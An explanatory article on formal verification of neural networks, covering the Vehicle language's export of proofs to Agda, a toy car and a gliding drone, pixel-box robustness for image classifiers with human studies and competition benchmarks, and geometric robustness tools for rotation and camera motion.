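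Vehicle must detect when the network changes. Agda users may check their proofs several times a minute, so running the verifier each time is impractical. Vehicle therefore caches the query tree and the results, along with the location and hash of each network file and dataset. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. When Agda checks the theorem, Vehicle recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. If someone has retrained the network, its hash no longer matches and the proof fails until the verifier has run again.

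The export also has to handle Agda's distinction between truth values, which a program can compute, and propositions, which someone has to prove. Vehicle has a single type for both. Comparing two given numbers can be either, but a claim about every possible input to the network can only be a proposition, because Agda contains no network to run. The compiler works out from the context which version each expression needs, so users don't need to know about the distinction.

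### What is proved about Vehicle itself

Daggitt and colleagues gave precise mathematical meanings to Vehicle's core language, the verifier queries and the loss functions. They proved in Agda that the translations from the core language into queries and into loss functions are sound. They also proved that the queries and the loss function for a property are equivalent "in some general sense". These results matter because the compiler takes over a step that engineers otherwise do by hand, and an undetected error in the compiler would affect every user.

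They did not formalise the export to theorem provers. The 2026 paper adds a short pen-and-paper proof that the step separating truth values from propositions preserves meaning, assuming the type checker and two other parts of the compiler work correctly. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge there that anyone who uses an exported theorem has to trust the Vehicle compiler as well as the theorem prover, but they consider the risk of a mismatch low because the language is so small. That seems reasonable for a specification like the car's, but the compiler people run is a Haskell program, and a theorem about the translation does not rule out bugs in that program.

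The proof also relies on the verifier, Marabou. If Marabou wrongly reports that a query has no solution, Agda accepts the theorem anyway. Marabou can produce proof certificates that a simpler program can check, and Cordeiro and colleagues mention a checker written in the theorem prover Imandra, which is slower because it uses exact arithmetic. Daggitt and colleagues are exploring whether Vehicle could pass such certificates to Agda, so that the Agda proof would no longer depend on trusting Marabou.

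Vehicle also leaves out rounding, since it treats the network as a function on exact numbers. For the car, an engineer could allow for rounding by verifying a limit of 1.2 instead of 1.25. Rounding errors of up to 5 centimetres per step in the network's output would then be harmless.

### What Vehicle rejects

Vehicle cannot prove anything that Marabou cannot, so every condition has to be linear. A condition can multiply or divide variables by constants, such as 8, but cannot multiply variables by each other. If the car measured the road's width w and normalised its position as (x + w) / 2w, the equation for x₀ would contain the product of x₀ and w, and Vehicle would reject the specification. If w is fixed for each road, the user can declare it as a parameter and supply its value before compilation, but a road of a different width then requires a new proof.

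Vehicle also rejects alternating quantifiers, such as "for every current reading, there is a previous reading at which the controller leaves the velocity unchanged". A query can check whether some vector violates a condition. But this property is violated only if, for some current reading, the controller changes the velocity at every previous reading, and no single vector can show that.

When the compiler rejects a specification, Vehicle uses its type checker to trace and report the cause, which is more helpful than a bare error from the verifier. The cause can be hard to find by hand, because some specifications are over 300 lines long and a product of two variables may appear only after several definitions have been combined.

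For switches, Vehicle's compiler produces the separate queries for 0 and 1 so that the user doesn't have to write them, but the verifier still has just as many to prove. Vehicle therefore addresses the shortage of tools that Daggitt and colleagues originally called the embedding gap, at least for linear mappings, but most vectors still correspond to no real input.

### When the car divides by 10

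A more serious problem arises if `normalise` differs from the code in the car. Vehicle compiles whatever mapping the user declares and cannot check it against the car's software.

Take a network that computes

y₀ = 5 − 16x₀ + 8x₁.

It passes verification because y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ is 5 for every input, which is between 2.75 and 5.25. With the declared mapping, its output is x′ − 2x + 1, so it deviates from the ideal by exactly 1 metre, within the limit of 1.25.

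Now suppose a programmer has widened the sensor's range and the car's software calculates (x + 4) / 10. The car starts at rest on the centre line with no wind and a perfect sensor. The wind rises by 1 at each step, which the theorem allows. After the first step the car is at 1 metre whatever the software does, because the controller hasn't acted yet. The mappings lead to different results from then on:

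| | Declared: (x + 4) / 8 | In the car: (x + 4) / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network inputs after the first step | 0.625 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| Change in velocity | −1 | +0.2 |
| Position after the second step | 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 m | 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2 m |

The car is off the road after two steps, even though the verifier proved the network property and Agda accepted the safety theorem. Both results are correct, but they apply to a car that divides by 8. Even the ideal network, y₀ = 4 − 16x₀ + 8x₁, would settle 1 metre from the centre line in a steady wind.

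Monitoring the network's inputs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because all the numbers in the table lie within the verified range. Only readings below about −3.06 metres would fall outside it. The hashes wouldn't reveal it either, because they link the exported code to a network file on the computer where Agda runs, although Vehicle's package page describes the code as "tightly linked to the actual deployed network". The software that normalises the readings has no hash in the cache, and nothing ensures that the car has the same network file.

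Verification does offer some protection against a different mistake, in which the declared mapping differs from the one used in training. The car's specification, like that of ACAS Xu, exists in two versions. The paper that introduced the example normalises the readings, while the listings in Vehicle's tutorial and in the 2026 paper feed them to the network in metres. The network above fails the tutorial's version because it outputs 5 when both readings are 0, and the lemma allows less than 1.25. A network trained with one mapping will rarely satisfy a property stated with another, so the proof usually fails when these mappings differ, but it does not reveal the mismatch in the car, which shows up only when the car is driven.

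The simplest remedy is to move the mapping into the network file. The first layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so we can divide its weights by 8 and adjust its constants to account for the added 4. The network then takes inputs in metres, so the tutorial's version of the specification is correct. The verifier checks the mapping together with the network, and the hash covers both.

If the mapping has to stay in separate code, a test can compare that code with `normalise`. If the code computes ax + b, two different readings determine both constants. The test needs more readings if the code might also cut off extreme values or treat some of them specially. Neither remedy proves that the sensor measures in metres or that its error stays below 0.25, so these remain assumptions about the world.

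### From a toy car to gliders and medical devices

Daggitt and colleagues describe the car as a toy scenario. It doesn't need a neural network, because the formula x′ − 2x would control it perfectly. They also say that Vehicle works only where someone can write down what correct behaviour is, and they do not consider it easily applicable to language or computer vision, which lack clear criteria for correctness. For example, it is not obvious how to write a lemma for "this picture shows a dog" in the way that the controller's lemma is written in metres.

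Even where the quantities are physical, useful properties can be hard to obtain. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) is about a simulated drone a few centimetres across, modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. A neural network steers the drone by shifting its centre of mass and is supposed to keep it close to a straight descending path. The network has six inputs and three small hidden layers, and learned from 216 recorded actions of a conventional controller.

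The ideal property would be that the drone eventually stays within a small distance of the path from any starting point. No available tool could handle this, because Marabou does not support the differential equations of flight and CORA, the other tool used, covers only limited periods of time. The specification, written in Vehicle and checked with Marabou, therefore covers the controller's individual commands. For example, whenever the drone is more than a distance y* above the path, the network should make it pitch down. This condition relates height to horizontal position, so the inputs it covers do not form a simple box, but it is still linear and Vehicle accepts it.

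The property is more useful when the proof succeeds for a smaller y*. For a drone above the path, the ordinary network needed a y* of 46, and training aimed at robustness or at the properties themselves reduced this to between 27 and 30. For a drone below the path, all four networks needed 42. The horizontal positions in the study range only from 0.48 to 41.7. If the heights span a similar distance, hardly any permitted inputs lie that far from the path, so the property is almost vacuous. Kessler and colleagues call the guaranteed region too wide to be useful. Writing the property in physical quantities at least makes this weakness easy to see.

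Their robustness property was even further from what they intended. They wanted the change in output to be at most a constant L times the change in input. Marabou could not handle the input distance in that formula, so they instead required the output to change by less than L/ε for any input change of up to ε. With L and ε both at 0.01, this allows the output to change by almost 1, while the original condition allows at most 0.0001. All the tested points passed at that setting, but passing such a loose test is little evidence that the network is robust. They also wrote this property in normalised numbers to avoid scaling problems, and so gave up the physical units that Vehicle is meant to preserve.

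Normalisation also caused trouble for the drone, because CORA, which analyses the network together with the equations of flight, does not support it. Kessler and colleagues trained the network on normalised data and then added the conversion as extra layers at the beginning and end, much like the remedy for the car. They could then use CORA to show that the more robustly trained network brings the drone within a distance of 2 of the path after 20 seconds. The result covers a range of starting heights but only one value for each of the other five quantities, and some calculations took more than eight hours. The researchers think that poor support for normalisation can decide whether verification succeeds, and that papers on verification algorithms often overlook this problem.

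In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues extend Vehicle to export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra as well as Agda, and they prove the car safe in all four theorem provers. The check for a changed network file works only in Agda and Rocq, so users of the other two have to make sure themselves that the theorem still refers to the current network.

They also used Rocq to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe over unlimited time. Unlike the car, this device changes continuously, and its model consists of differential equations. They believe this is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover. Teuber and colleagues had earlier proved guarantees over unlimited time too, but they used separate tools for the network and its surroundings and joined the two proofs by hand on paper. Vehicle replaces that manual step with a shared specification.

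Daggitt lists a network intrusion detector and a drug-delivery system among the other applications, and an industrial research laboratory among the users. He describes the compilation algorithm as only partial so far. Vehicle has no stable version yet, according to its documentation.

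## Images: a box of pixel values standing for "looks the same"

Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a dog" that could do what the controller's lemma did for the car. Researchers who verify image classifiers usually avoid needing one by checking local robustness around pictures that people have already labelled. The usual region is an ε-cube, also called an ℓ∞ ball. For a picture x₀ with n brightness values between 0 and 1, the property is:

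for every x with 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 and |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i, the network gives x the label of x₀.

Interest in this property goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes too small to see could alter the answers of even the most accurate networks, as Cordeiro and colleagues recount.

The embedding function causes little trouble here. It typically divides brightness levels from 0 to 255 by 255, so anyone can reverse it and look at the resulting picture. But M, the set of real inputs the property should cover, has no definition. It should contain every picture that looks the same as x₀, and the box is only a guess at which pictures those are.

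### A shifted edge and a faint stroke

Much of the early work used MNIST, a collection of white-on-black images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. A typical ε for these images is 0.3.

If a picture of that size has a black left half and a white right half, moving the edge one pixel to the left changes one column of 28 pixels from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest the same. Few people would notice, but the shifted picture lies outside the box for every ε below 1, so it is an uncovered input. If each pixel records the average light falling on it, moving the edge by a fraction t of a pixel changes the column by t. The box then covers shifts of up to 0.3 of a pixel at ε = 0.3, and up to 0.004 of a pixel at ε = 1/255, a value that appears in current benchmarks for colour photographs.

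The same box also contains images far from the original. If all 784 pixels change by 0.3, the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is √784 × 0.3 = 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Such a change is always possible because any value between 0 and 1 can move by 0.3 in at least one direction. For comparison, Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched MNIST for the closest pairs of different digits, one by number of changed pixels and the other by the sum of the changes. The search left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s.

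| Change | Largest change in one pixel | Euclidean distance | Inside the box at ε = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge moved by one pixel | 1.0 | 5.3 | no |
| From a 7 to a 9 | 0.996 | 3.21 | no |
| From a 3 to a 7 | 1.0 | 4.86 | no |
| Every pixel changed by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | yes |

In Euclidean distance, the 9 is much closer to the 7 than the far corners of the box are, but it is outside the box because at least one pixel differs by almost the full range. Goodfellow presents these figures as a reason not to use Euclidean distance. A Euclidean ball wide enough to include ordinary noise would also include the 9, while a limit on each pixel excludes it.

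Whether the box contains a different digit therefore depends on pictures outside the dataset. At ε = 0.3, the box can include a picture with a new stroke at 30% of full brightness and an old one faded to 70%. At 0.4, those figures become 40% and 60%. At 0.5, every box contains the same uniform grey picture, so no network can meet the specification for images of two different digits.

### What people see inside the box

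Two studies from 2018 and 2020 examined whether people agree that pictures within such limits look the same. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argued that closeness by such a measure is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike. Part of their evidence is that changes of up to 25/255 per pixel value could reliably mislead people about what was shown in pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

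Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the idea on networks that others had trained to be robust, including one with a proof of robustness. They tried to make images inside the box that people would read as a different digit. For each of 100 random MNIST test images, a program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, found the closest match, and used it to alter the original by the full limit of 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

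Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the picture agreed on a digit other than the original. The unaltered digits caused almost no disagreement, since everyone gave the same answer for 98 of 100. For the altered ones, the success rates were:

| Limit | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
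|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Limiting how many pixels could change, but not how much each could change, worked no better as a stand-in for "looks the same". The program succeeded on 55% of the digits under this limit, and a typical success changed only about 25 of the 784 pixels.

The network with a proof came from Zhang and colleagues, who had shown that it gives the right label throughout the box at ε = 0.4 for at least 87% of the test images. On the program's 100 pictures at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the pictures altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The network wasn't guessing, though Tramèr and colleagues call the 12% no better than chance. People no longer gave the original label to 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the hand-altered ones, so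 a network that always kept the original label would agree with them 63% and 12% of the time.

The proof is correct, but the box wrongly includes these pictures. A network that agreed with people everywhere would fail verification at ε = 0.4 for most of the images that the researcher altered by hand. The researcher was deliberately trying to change the digit, and random noise of the same size would rarely do so. But verification covers every point in the box, so one such picture is enough to make the property wrong.

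A network can pass such a test by first rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. If a digit is purely black and white, rounding turns every picture in its box at ε = 0.4 back into the original, so the network passes for every such digit that it classifies correctly. It also never reacts to a faint new stroke.

Tramèr and colleagues also give a mathematical model of how training can produce this insensitivity. In a simplified version, each input has two important numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and it has almost no connection with the label in general, but in a tidied-up dataset it matches the label nearly every time. A network that uses only the second number does very well on test data from the same dataset, and a verifier will prove that its output stays the same under any change of up to 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 in the first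 number reverses the true label without affecting the network's output. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half may act like the second number, because it predicts the digit 8 fairly well and is robust to changes of 0.4.

Networks designed or trained to be robust agreed with people less often than an ordinary one did. Among altered pictures that people labeled differently from the originals at ε = 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, while two of the robust networks agreed on none. At ε = 0.4, the ordinary network agreed on 51%, and the same two robust networks on 8% and 16%. These percentages come from a few dozen pictures at most, but the direction was consistent. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training improved agreement, though networks trained for a large ε still did worse than the ordinary one.

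Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an ideal measure of distance between images is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under their ideal measure, any picture of a 3, for example, is closer to every other 3 than to any picture of something else. One labelled example of each digit would then be enough to classify every picture, by choosing the nearest example. Local robustness requires much less. A region for "looks the same as this 3" does not have to include 3s in other people's handwriting, so the result doesn't rule out regions that fit better than a box.

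### Smaller boxes and the 2026 benchmarks

Since those studies, verification researchers have paid more attention to colour photographs, for which they use much smaller boxes. In 2020, most benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, were image classifiers, mainly for MNIST, according to the competition's benchmark repository. In 2026, according to the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, 8 of 30 benchmarks test whether a network's answer stays the same under bounded changes to the pixels of dataset images. These 8 contain 975 of the 3,618 instances, where an instance is a network paired with a query.

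| Benchmark | Source of the images | ε in the description | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 60 |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | German road signs | 1 to 15, apparently out of 255 | 45 |
| VGGNet16 | ImageNet | none | 18 |
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR-100 | none | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet | none | 200 |
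| CORA | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | none | 180 |
| YOLO | none named | none | 72 |

The first four descriptions explicitly limit the change in each pixel value, although some VGGNet16 queries let only a single pixel vary. The other four define the shape of the region less explicitly. The count leaves out a benchmark that mixes image and aircraft queries, seven that have no description yet, and several that derive their regions from camera movement or from a second network that generates images. By the same reading, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 7 such benchmarks out of 25. The share of benchmarks that use image boxes has fallen since 2020, mostly because benchmarks on other subjects have been added. Challenging Certified Training, which uses standard boxes, was new in 2026.

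The largest ε that the descriptions give for ordinary photographs is 8/255. This is about a third of the limit at which Sharif and colleagues' participants made mistakes, and half the 16/255 that, according to Tramèr and colleagues, can make a photograph of a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. No human study cited here found that the class changed at 8/255 or below, so wrongly included pictures are probably a minor problem for these boxes. Pictures that look the same but fall outside the box are a bigger problem. At 8/255, the box covers a shift of a sharp edge by at most 0.03 of a pixel.

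Training a network to be robust over larger boxes lowers its accuracy, which limits how far researchers can enlarge them. In the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, networks trained for ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10 classify 84% to 85% of unaltered test images correctly, while those trained for 8/255 classify less than 58% correctly.

### When the box is the property itself

Sometimes the box is what the user actually means, rather than a stand-in for "looks the same". A camera that stores brightness in 256 levels rounds each value by at most half a level. The unrounded images that it would store as a given file therefore fill a box around that file with ε = 1/510 (half a level out of 255). If the user wants to know whether rounding could have changed the answer, this box contains exactly the images that need checking.

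The same applies to any sensor with a guaranteed limit on its error at each pixel, and to an attacker who can change each value by at most ε. The objection from the human studies also doesn't apply in these cases, because if sensor error makes a handwritten 3 look like an 8, the digit on the paper is still a 3 and "3" is still the right answer. When the boxes around two different digits overlap, no network can classify every image in both boxes correctly, so verification correctly fails for at least one of them.

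It is unclear how often such limits exist in practice. A dead pixel can be off by the full range of pixel values, and someone who can edit an image file can usually change a few pixels completely or shift the whole picture. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that no single, simply defined kind of change is likely to cover everything a deployed network will face. It lists fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects among attacks that are hard to define mathematically.

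The box is useful even where it is only an approximation. At ε = 1/255, a counterexample is a picture that the network labels differently from the original although nobody could tell the two apart, which is a fault under any reading of "looks the same". Finding a counterexample is therefore more informative than proving that none exists. The box is also easy to specify and reproduce, because an image and one number define it, and two research groups can compare results without agreeing on a camera model or a theory of perception. Goodfellow notes that such measures are convenient to implement and to study mathematically. Proving the property can still take a lot of computation. In tests for Challenging Certified Training, the competition's winning verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

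### From one picture to all pictures

A single box covers one picture and its close variants. The user wants the network to be right about pictures nobody has taken yet, so there is a second approximation on top of the first. The usual one is the union of the boxes around all the pictures in a dataset:

R = B(x₁, ε) ∪ B(x₂, ε) ∪ … ∪ B(x_N, ε),

where B(xₖ, ε) is the box around picture xₖ. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that N may run from thousands to hundreds of millions, too many to write into a specification directly.

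Even with a very large N, the boxes would leave out almost every new picture. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a new picture is in a box at ε = 1/255 only if every value is within one brightness level of the corresponding value in the same dataset image. Two photographs of the same scene from a camera on a tripod fail this test if noise changes a single value by two levels. Anyone who could confirm that a new picture lies in one of the boxes could also label it without the network, by looking up the label of the dataset image at the centre.

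Such results are better read as a statistical sample. Challenging Certified Training ran 10,000 test images through each of six networks and recorded the share that the network classified correctly and a verifier could prove it classified correctly throughout the box. For one network at ε = 8/255, this share was 35.49%. If the test images are a random sample, the share for new images from the same source should be within about one percentage point of that. For another network at 2/255, the proved share was 60%, but 14% of the queries timed out, so the true share could be anywhere from 60% to 75%.

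This reading does not work for most of the competition's own queries, because the proposers didn't choose the images at random. For ViT, they removed images that a simple method could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. For CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the easy cases and kept some images with known counterexamples. This selection makes sense for comparing verifiers, but it makes the share of queries proved a poor measure of how robust the networks are.

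Even a proper random sample represents only the source it was drawn from. Tramèr and colleagues note that datasets are often cleaned and standardised, and that the digits in MNIST are centred and straightened, so even an endless supply of them might never include the altered digits from their study. The traffic sign benchmark's 45 queries use five values of ε and three random images for each of three networks, so at most nine German photographs stand for road signs in general. Proving all 45 would not have revealed that one of the networks is less accurate on photographs from other countries. It is right about 96% of the German test images, but 88% of Belgian photographs and 82% of Chinese ones, counting only the kinds of sign that each collection shares with the German one.

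## Rotation, lighting and camera position: regions over a few physical parameters

If a camera on a car comes loose and tilts by 5 degrees, the road signs in its pictures tilt too. People can still read them, but a tilted picture, like one with a shifted edge, lies outside any useful pixel box around the original. An alternative is to let the angle vary instead of the pixels and have a known formula produce the picture. If g(θ) is the picture x₀ turned by θ degrees, the property becomes:

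for every θ from −10 to 10, the network gives g(θ) the label of x₀.

The problem space is now a range of angles, and g is part of the embedding function. An engineer who can't tell whether ε = 8/255 is large can still judge whether a camera bracket might slip by 10 degrees. But the verifier still has to handle pixel vectors, and the formula that produces them contains sines, cosines and products.

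### One pixel of a turned picture

Take a black picture, 29 by 29 pixels, with a white vertical line one pixel wide through its centre. Suppose we turn it clockwise by 7 degrees and want the brightness of the pixel 2 to the right of the centre and 12 above it. The formula works backwards. Turning that position back by 7 degrees gives the place in the original picture where the brightness comes from:

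- across: 2 cos 7° − 12 sin 7° = 0.523
- up: 2 sin 7° + 12 cos 7° = 12.154

No pixel has its centre there, so bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, with more weight on the closer ones. The point is 0.523 of a pixel to the right of the white line, so the two white pixels among the four get 1 − 0.523 = 0.477 of the weight. The other two are black, so the new pixel has a brightness of 0.477.

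For any other angle between −10 and 10 degrees, the same calculation gives

max(0, 1 − |2 cos θ − 12 sin θ|).

This pixel stays black up to about 4.7 degrees, is fully white at 9.5 and has begun to fade again by 10.

### A curve and the box around it

The angle alone determines the picture, so the rotated pictures form a curve in a space of 29 × 29 = 841 dimensions. The smallest box around this curve gives each pixel its own range, and pixels inside the box vary independently. In the row 12 pixels above the centre, the line sweeps across five pixels. Each is black at some angles and white at others, so each gets the full range from 0 to 1. The box therefore contains a picture in which all five are white and the line has spread into a wedge, and another in which all five are black and the line has a gap. No angle produces either picture, so both are meaningless points that can cause false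 alarms.

Some of the extra pictures look like something with a different label. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) give an example in which the pixel-by-pixel average of two pictures of a 3 at different angles looks like an 8. They also prove that a common type of verifier, which encloses each layer between linear bounds, cannot prove the label of two pictures in one pass without proving the same label for their average. A network that reads both 3s and the 8 correctly will therefore fail verification unless the range of angles is split so that the two 3s belong to different passes.

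Splitting helps with the white line too. Between 7 and 8 degrees, the pixel from the example goes from 0.477 to 0.690, so the box gives it a range of 0.21 instead of 1. Bounds that depend on the angle help more. On this interval the brightness is so close to linear in the angle that it fits between two parallel lines less than 0.001 apart. With such bounds the pixels no longer vary independently, because they all share the same angle.

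Testing would not establish how a network behaves at every rotation angle, because even a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees leave gaps of 0.00009 degrees, as Mohapatra and colleagues point out.

### Finding the lines

Most pixels in a real picture follow a more complicated curve than the one above. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepG, a tool that finds a lower and an upper line for each curve. They illustrate it with one pixel of a handwritten digit and angles φ from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees).

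DeepG first samples some angles, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, where the pixel's brightness is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line that stays at or below all five values and is closest to them on average is 1.07 − 0.90φ. It cannot be a valid lower bound for every angle, because at φ = 0 it gives a brightness of 1.07, which is brighter than white.

DeepG then finds how far the line can rise above the true curve. It calculates a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the brightness can change with the angle, which also limits how far the curve can dip between two checked angles. It keeps dividing the interval until it has found the line's greatest height above the curve to within a chosen tolerance. In the example, that height is 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02. Lowering the line by both amounts gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which does not exceed the curve at any angle in the interval.

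Balunović and colleagues compared these bounds with ordinary intervals for each pixel, using the same verifier and the same splits. The percentages refer to the images that the network classified correctly, out of 100 chosen at random.

| Images | Permitted change | Proved with intervals | Proved with lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation ±30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | shift of ±2 pixels in each direction | 0% | 77.0% |
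| MNIST | rotation ±5°, size ±5%, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±1°, size ±1%, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 0% | 54.4% |

These rates also depend on training. For shifts of up to 2 pixels, DeepG's bounds were enough to verify only 12% of images on an ordinarily trained network, compared with 77% on one trained with shifted images and deliberately chosen pixel noise. Much of that difference comes from real faults in the ordinary network, since randomly chosen shifts made it misclassify 52% of the images.

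DeepG was slow. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced its repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that detect runways during landing. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, their tool, Super-DeepG, took 0.40 seconds per image, while DeepG, which cannot use a graphics processor, took 211. The faster speed makes it practical to split the range of angles into smaller pieces. With 6-degree pieces, Super-DeepG verified 86 of 100 images, and with 1-degree pieces it verified all 98 that the network classified correctly.

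Fine splitting cannot always make up for loose bounds. FGV, a fast, earlier interval-based tool, verified only 23 of 100 CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, even after splitting the range into ten million pieces. Super-DeepG verified 65 with only twenty pieces. On networks trained specifically for FGV, though, the two tools verified about the same number of images.

Larger images remain difficult. Cohen and colleagues tested a TinyImageNet classifier from the annual verification competition, which had not been trained specifically for rotation. Using 500 pieces per image, they proved that the classification held for rotations of up to 5 degrees on 18 of 100 images. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) seeks a better description of the curve itself, using a learned image generator to represent it as a chain of line segments. This gave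 pixel ranges about 40% narrower than DeepG's.

### The transformation as the first layers of the network

For the car and the drone, engineers moved the conversion of units into the network file. Semantify-NN, a tool by Mohapatra and colleagues, does the same with changes to a picture. It puts g in front of the classifier as extra layers, so the combined network takes an angle or a change in brightness as its input. A query about the combined network then has one or two inputs instead of thousands, and its precondition can be as short as −10 ≤ X_0 ≤ 10.

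Brightness and contrast fit this scheme exactly. A pixel value v becomes z = (1 + c)v + b, where c is the change in contrast and b the change in brightness, and anything below 0 or above 1 is cut off. Two ReLUs do the cutting:

relu(z) − relu(z − 1).

For z = 1.1 this gives 1.1 − 0.1 = 1, as it should. A shift in hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel, also needs just one layer of ReLUs. The verifier may still overestimate the range of values inside these layers, but the specification contains no meaningless points.

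For one CIFAR-10 network, Mohapatra and colleagues first converted hue changes into a pixel box and could prove robustness only up to an average of 0.4 degrees on the colour wheel. Using the extra layers raised the average to 24 degrees, and splitting the range raised it to 108. A search for counterexamples first succeeded at 118 degrees on average, so little of the range remained undecided. Each proof rules out only one randomly chosen wrong label, which is easier than ruling out all of them.

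Stating the limit in degrees of hue also lets people see when it is too generous. For a network that reads German road signs, the average proved limit was 139 degrees. A shift of 120 degrees turns red into green or blue, and on a road sign a red ring marks a prohibition while a blue disc marks an instruction. It is at least debatable whether the label should stay the same after such a change, and a road sign designer could settle the question without knowing anything about neural networks.

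Rotation has no exact ReLU form, so the verifier has to bound the layer, and the bounds are almost useless unless the range of angles is split. Without splitting, the largest rotation it could verify for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.008 degrees. Mohapatra and colleagues cut the range into half-degree pieces and each piece into 100 parts. The verifier computes bounds for each part separately but merges them at every layer, so it needs only one pass per half degree. This raised the average to 10.7 degrees. Their search found counterexamples only at 30.8 degrees on average, and nobody knows whether the network is right between those angles. For a digit classifier, the same procedure raised the largest verified rotation from 0.17 to 43.3 degrees, with counterexamples at 48.

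The rotated images differ slightly between these tools. Mohapatra and colleagues weight neighbouring pixels by straight-line distance, while DeepG and Super-DeepG use bilinear interpolation. With the straight-line weights, the pixel from the white line example has a brightness of 0.466 at 7 degrees instead of 0.477, a difference of almost three levels out of 255. Some current benchmarks consider changes of only one level. A certificate for "rotation by up to 10 degrees" therefore has to specify the interpolation too.

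### Moving the camera

Turning a camera around the axis of its lens rotates the picture. The effect of moving the camera sideways is harder to calculate, because near objects shift more than distant ones. A photograph does not record how far away anything is, so the calculation requires some model of the scene.

That information can come from a three-dimensional scan. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, the MetaRoom benchmark in the verification competition uses dense scans of indoor scenes to calculate what a camera would see from slightly different positions. The benchmark then takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the movement, so its queries are boxes again. The size of the permitted movements cannot be worked out from the pixel bounds alone. Ladner and colleagues give it as around 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or 0.00025 degrees (about one arcsecond). A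 robot's camera would move more than that whenever the robot drove over a floor tile.

If the scene is flat, no scan is necessary, because a formula called a homography relates any two views of a flat surface. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses this formula to derive pixel values directly from the camera's position and orientation, and extends the kind of line-fitting described above to three-dimensional camera motion. It reports bounds up to 7% tighter than those of earlier work, calculated up to 89% faster. The method revealed systematic weaknesses to changes of viewpoint in networks from the verification competition, and showed that a runway classifier was also vulnerable to camera motion. The assumption of a flat scene suits a runway, which is close to flat, better than it would suit a furnished room.

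Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, verify a network that lands an aircraft using a camera. They calculate the camera's picture from the aircraft's position and pitch instead of using photographs. They model the runway as two parallel lines, 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart, and the picture as 16 by 16 pixels that are either black or white. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point's distance from the centre of the picture is proportional to its sideways offset divided by how far away it is. A runway edge 20 metres to the side therefore appears twice as far from the centre at 500 metres as at 1,000.

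ReLU layers cannot carry out this division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid it by representing the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. A pixel is then white if the edge crosses one of its four sides, which a standard line-crossing test can check using only the signs of a few linear expressions. ReLUs can compare signs, because a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |a| is relu(a) + relu(−a). The camera layers need 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, or 34,816 across all pixels and both edges, compared with 256 in the controller.

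They divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes, each one pixel wide, and the verifier took an average of 76 seconds per cube. For each cube, it had to show that the commanded pitch rate differs by at most 1.1 radians per second from the command at the cube's centre. A separate analysis of the flight equations had shown that this bound is enough to avoid a particular unsafe state. That analysis covers 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 50 metres of flight at 25 metres per second.

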